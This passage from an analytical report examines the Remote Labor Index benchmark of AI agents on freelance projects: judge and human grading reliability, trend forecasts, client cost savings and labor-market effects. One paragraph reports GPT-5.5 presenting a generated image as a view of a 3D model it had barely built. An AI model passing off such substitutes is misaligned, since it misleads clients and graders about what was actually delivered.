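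The judge was better at ranking models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 means the same order, and placed both newer models well above the earlier ones. CAIS concluded that an automated judge can track relative progress but cannot measure how much work AI can do. The evidence that it can track relative progress is fairly weak, because CAIS names only six models in the trial and human evaluators gave the four earlier ones nearly equal scores.

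The client asked for a 3D model of the new bathroom design and photorealistic views of it. GPT-5.5 made only a crude model and presented a generated picture as a view of that model. A judge that cannot reliably operate 3D software is likely to miss the substitution, so it has much the same limitations as the AI worker it grades.

This also suggests why the calibration failed. Earlier agents often made mistakes that were obvious in a picture or a list of files, so a threshold based on those mistakes could separate good work from bad. Newer agents produce work that looks finished and has faults that are harder to find, so the judge passes too much of it when using the same threshold.

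An automated judge can agree with human evaluators on most projects and still get the overall score wrong by this much. The judge passed 28 more of GPT-5.5's 240 projects than the human evaluators did, so they disagreed on at least 28. They could still have agreed on as many as 88% of the projects, even though the judge's score was nearly triple the humans' score. The same caution applies to GDPval's automated grader. According to CAIS, OpenAI found that it agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. That finding does not show whether the grader gives the right overall score.

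### Whether short human reviews can remain reliable

Human evaluators can open the 3D model but may not have time to examine it properly. The bathroom and apartment brief asks for more than 25 files, so an evaluator following the 20-minute guideline from the launch has less than a minute for each, even before looking at the professional's versions.

An evaluator can fail a project for one obvious flaw but should check every important part before passing it. As AI work improves, evaluators who run out of time are more likely to miss a hidden flaw than to report one that isn't there, which would push scores up.

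Majority voting helps only if evaluators make different mistakes. If each of three evaluators independently had a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw, the majority would miss it about 10% of the time. But if the flaw is inside a file that none of them has time to inspect, all three are likely to miss it.

If evaluators wrongly passed 10% of unacceptable deliverables and never failed an acceptable one, a reported score of 41.3% would correspond to a true rate of about 35%. If they instead wrongly failed 10% of acceptable deliverables and made no other mistakes, the true rate would be about 46%. Errors of this size would change the estimate noticeably but could not explain the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%.

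Rechecking every pass, as the team did at launch, is also harder now, because Fable 5.2 alone has 99 passes, while the six agents in the main results had 25 between them. CAIS did not publish a new agreement rate, average review time or audit with its July results. The main evidence that the grading is reliable therefore still comes from the launch, when almost everything failed. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall and proposed more experienced evaluators and longer reviews to offset this. Both would make human grading more expensive.

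## Whether the index can forecast effects on jobs and the economy

Mazeika and colleagues built the index partly to help people forecast AI's effects on the labor market. They argue that discussions of automation need a common body of evidence. Every agent attempts the same projects, so a higher score reflects a better agent or setup rather than easier work. Each project also has a price, which ties the results to what clients spend. Agents have to be able to do a kind of work before clients can give it to them, so rising scores might give workers and governments some warning.

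Mazeika and colleagues also argue that AI may affect employment differently from earlier machines. The electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but they could retrain for jobs it could not do. An AI that could do all current remote work could probably do people's new jobs too, because it would need many of the general cognitive skills that people use to learn new work. The argument would not hold if developers had trained the AI so narrowly on existing projects that it failed on unfamiliar ones.

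*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes how technology displaces workers from some tasks while creating new ones that need human labor. These new tasks are a common reason for optimism about automation, but they would protect workers less if AI could also do them. The best agent still fails most RLI projects, and the index leaves out work with clients and teams, so displaced workers would have other work to move into. Even if AI could do every new job, employers might still hire people for some of them, since employers would compare costs and some customers would prefer a person.

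### How far the trend can be extended

The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 12 months, doubling about every three months. Another doubling would bring it to 83% in February 2027. The score cannot exceed 100%, so growth at this rate has to end within about four months of the November result.

An S-shaped curve avoids the problem. The standard version, the logistic curve, assumes that the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) grow by the same factor in each period. The odds were 0.025/0.975, or 0.026, at launch and 0.413/0.587, or 0.70, in November 2026. They grew 27-fold, or 2.29-fold every three months. Three more months of that growth would raise the odds to 1.61, which is a success rate of 62%.

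An S-curve can also level off below 100%, for example if some briefs are unclear or some professionals' work is unusually hard to match. The last column of the table assumes a ceiling of 60%, chosen only for illustration.

| Date | Steady doubling | S-curve toward 100% | S-curve toward 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 16% | 19% | 22% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
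| February 2027 | 83% | 62% | 51% |
| May 2027 | Over 100% | 79% | 56% |
| November 2027 | Over 100% | 95% | 60% |

All three curves pass through the October 2025 and November 2026 scores, so we cannot tell from those scores which curve is right. Two points are enough to estimate a starting level and a growth rate, but not a ceiling. Fable 5's July score of 15.8% adds a third point. Its 95% interval, 12% to 21%, includes the July values of the first two curves and narrowly excludes that of the third. This is weak evidence against a ceiling, because the test setup also changed between launch and July.

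The forecast also depends heavily on one model. Without Fable 5.2, the best score in November would have been Opus 5.5's 21.3%. An S-curve that passes through that score and rises toward 100% would reach 47% in May 2027 instead of 79%.

Pass-or-fail grading can make steady improvement look sudden. In the earlier example of a job with ten essential parts, if an agent's success rate on each part rises from 70% to 90%, its chance of completing the whole job rises from 3% to 35%. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) studied more than 3,000 text-based job tasks, using over 17,000 evaluations by workers in those jobs. They found mostly gradual, broad improvement and little sign of AI suddenly mastering small groups of tasks. The steep rise on the RLI could be compatible with such gradual improvement, although most RLI projects involve much more than text.

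If automation rose steeply after a slow start, governments would have little time to respond. Windfall Trust's newsletter issue *Brief #1*, which discussed the RLI's launch results, also reported a theory that automation will come later but faster than expected. The best published RLI score stayed below 5% until July 2026 and passed 40% four months later.

### Why the method used for software tasks does not work here

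For software tasks, forecasters often use a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model has a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. A model that completes most ten-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and few ten-hour tasks has a time horizon of one hour. Researchers estimate the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths.

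In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons on the RLI, where a time horizon is the project length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. This did not work because the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased. An agent that completed 40% of projects at every length would have no time horizon. If it improved to 55% at every length, its time horizon would be unlimited, even though it still failed 45% of the projects.

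CAIS had so few successes that it could have missed a moderate decline in success rate with project length. If it had divided all 240 projects into four equal groups by length, Fable 5 would have averaged nine or ten successes in each, and the 95% interval for the success rate in a typical group would have run from about 9% to 27%. Length may also affect success within a single field, such as animation, without the effect showing when all fields are combined. CAIS said the result might change as models improve.

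Without a time horizon, forecasters lack a measure that can keep growing after the success rate nears 100%. They also have less basis for predicting which work agents will master next. If agents mastered short projects before long ones, a forecaster could use the typical length of freelance jobs to estimate which workers would face competition first. Someone who expects the RLI score to reach 60% still doesn't know which projects would make up the increase.

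### Whether a successful agent saves the client money

A client who uses an agent has to pay for failed attempts and for checking as well as for the work that succeeds. Consider a client with a $200 project, the median price on the index, who tries an agent first and hires a freelancer if the result is unusable. The expected cost is

cost of AI attempt + cost of checking + (1 − success rate) × $200

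The client saves money only if the attempt and the checking together cost less than the success rate times $200. At launch, that limit was $5. An attempt cost $2.34 on average, which left $2.66 for checking. That pays for about seven minutes of work at the index's average rate of $22 an hour.

At a success rate of 41.3%, the limit is $82.60. If an attempt costs $50 and checking takes half an hour, the expected total is about $178, so the client saves 11%. The $50 is an assumption, because Anthropic's product page doesn't list a cost per project for Fable 5.2. The calculation also assigns no value to failed attempts, although a freelancer might charge less than $200 to finish a good draft.

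Kan and colleagues argue that many tasks are already not worth the price of the best models, but prices are falling by a factor of 13 each year, according to a September 2026 article by Epoch AI. If that applied to this example, a year later the $50 attempt would cost less than $4 and the client would save about 34%. Checking the work would then cost more than the attempt, and cheaper models would do little to reduce the cost of checking unless clients could trust the work without inspecting it.

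### From cheaper projects to changes in employment

Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with very high scores would change these professions more than replace them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it to AI and checking the results, as programmers already do with coding agents. They reason that benchmark projects are clearly defined and self-contained, while a job also involves discussions with clients and knowledge of an organization's plans and policies. This argument is more convincing for an employee with varied duties than for a freelancer who sells the kind of finished product the index tests. It also doesn't establish how many people the profession would need.

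Epoch AI has seen a small change of this kind in its own work. Hong and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 became good enough at basic charts for Epoch to partly automate that step. For other work, a person still had to find and correct the model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason economic effects lag behind benchmark scores, and they expect larger effects as AI reaches an acceptable standard on more tasks. Even Fable 5.2, which leads the RLI, fell short of Epoch's employee standard in Hong's November 2026 test. These tests are weak evidence about the wider economy, since the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

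Adoption also depends on much more than AI's ability. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, measured adoption with a nationally representative US survey. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, workers were shown up to ten important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did regularly and which they used generative AI to help with. The paper calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because workers used AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers did.

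Bick and colleagues also tested exposure scores, which estimate how much AI could affect an occupation or task. Depending on the score used, they explained 5% to 53% of the variation in AI adoption between occupations. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than the scores predicted, possibly because of privacy or compliance rules or limited technical skills. Workers in jobs with a lot of autonomy used it more than predicted.

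The RLI measures what agents have done rather than what they might do. Like the exposure scores, though, it measures ability, which alone does not determine use. Freelancers and their clients may adopt AI faster than large employers because they have more autonomy. The survey does not show whether this is true for the recent models, because it ended before the July scores and covered help with tasks rather than complete replacement.

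Even full adoption would not reduce human work by the same percentage as the automation rate, because lower prices could lead clients to commission projects they would not have bought before. If agents took over 41% of all projects, clients would need to buy about 70% more for freelancers to keep the same number of projects. If agents took over 80%, clients would need to buy five times as many as before. New demand is therefore much less likely to make up for automation when the automation rate is high.

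Workers could also lose income without losing their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports a theory from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo that AI is holding down wages without reducing the number of jobs. The RLI would not show this, because its prices come from past projects, mostly from the previous five years. Mazeika and colleagues note that these prices probably understate the work's current value because they are not adjusted for inflation. If competition from AI lowers what freelancers can charge, the old prices could instead be too high.

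### What employment data and forecasts add

The most direct test would be to compare earnings and job postings on a marketplace such as Upwork before and after agents became able to do each kind of project. If automation reduces demand for freelancers, postings should fall first in the categories where agents succeed most often. Neither the original paper nor the July update makes this comparison.

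Data for the whole US labor market are a much weaker test, because a sharp fall in freelance animation work would barely affect them. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that its panel expected unemployment to rise only from 4.29% in July 2026 to 4.38% in June 2027. In September 2026, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reported growing evidence that the labor market was regaining momentum. Both assessments came before the 41.3% score. In a review of recent research, *Research on AI and the labor market*, Brookings found the evidence on AI's current effects inconclusive and called claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature.

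Longer-term forecasts show a modest decline in US employment. The median predictions in the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, are a 1% rise by 2027, a 0.5% fall by 2030 and a 4% fall by 2035. Such forecasts have to allow for events that no benchmark covers. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Bharat Chandar says a personal forecast summarizes how AI might affect work if everything else stayed the same, and leaves out events such as a ban on data centers.

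### How people have used the scores

Labor economists have mostly used other measures, such as surveys, exposure scores and records of chatbot conversations. Much of the discussion of the RLI comes from AI researchers, industry analysts and journalists.

Early commentary emphasized the failures. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, wrote that the study suggested AI couldn't replace people at work "if it tried". Scale AI said in its launch announcement that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation and that the immediate effect would be to assist workers. This was a fair description of what agents could do in October 2025, and US employment data from 2026 do not refute the prediction about jobs. But Scale AI's main evidence was a 97.5% failure rate from a single round of tests, which could not show how long scores would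 stay low. Within about a year, the best agent's failure rate was below 60%.

In January 2026, Hausenloy, a co-author of the paper, told The Washington Post (2026) that "The trend lines are there". The latest evidence was Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.3%, compared with 0.8% for Google's previous model. A difference of one project, three instead of two, is far too small to establish a trend, although the prediction of progress turned out to be right.

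Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, another co-author, instead emphasized the slow progress, saying in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that scores were still below 5% after six months. This was accurate, but a forecast based on it would have missed the rise to 15.8% in July.

After the July results, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked what would happen to online employment when the score reached 80%. Clark accepted that people would find new tasks but doubted that there would be enough of them, and expected organizations with few or no staff to take over parts of the economy. Clark bet that AI's economically useful abilities would grow faster than people could find work at which they still had an advantage. The November scores support the view that those abilities are growing quickly. The index does not measure how quickly people find such work,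 because it contains only existing kinds of work and does not track what displaced freelancers do next. For the same reason, it cannot establish whether Hinchcliffe is right to warn of a "labor cliff", in which automation outpaces the economy's ability to adapt.

CAIS wrote in July that the trend in scores "directly captures" how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing. The trend does capture changes in agents' ability to complete the test projects, but the scores do not measure how many clients have stopped hiring people.

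Later that month, CAIS cited the index when it launched a public tool that estimates wages lost to AI in each US state. According to CAIS's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), the estimates combine job cuts that companies attribute to AI with the average salaries of the affected workers. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026.

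CAIS presents the RLI as evidence of AI's growing ability to automate work, but does not list RLI scores among the inputs to the dashboard's estimates, so a higher score does not make the wage figures more accurate or confirm that AI caused the layoffs. CAIS acknowledges that the dashboard leaves out new jobs, productivity gains and re-employment. Someone who finds another job within two months therefore counts the same as someone out of work for a year.
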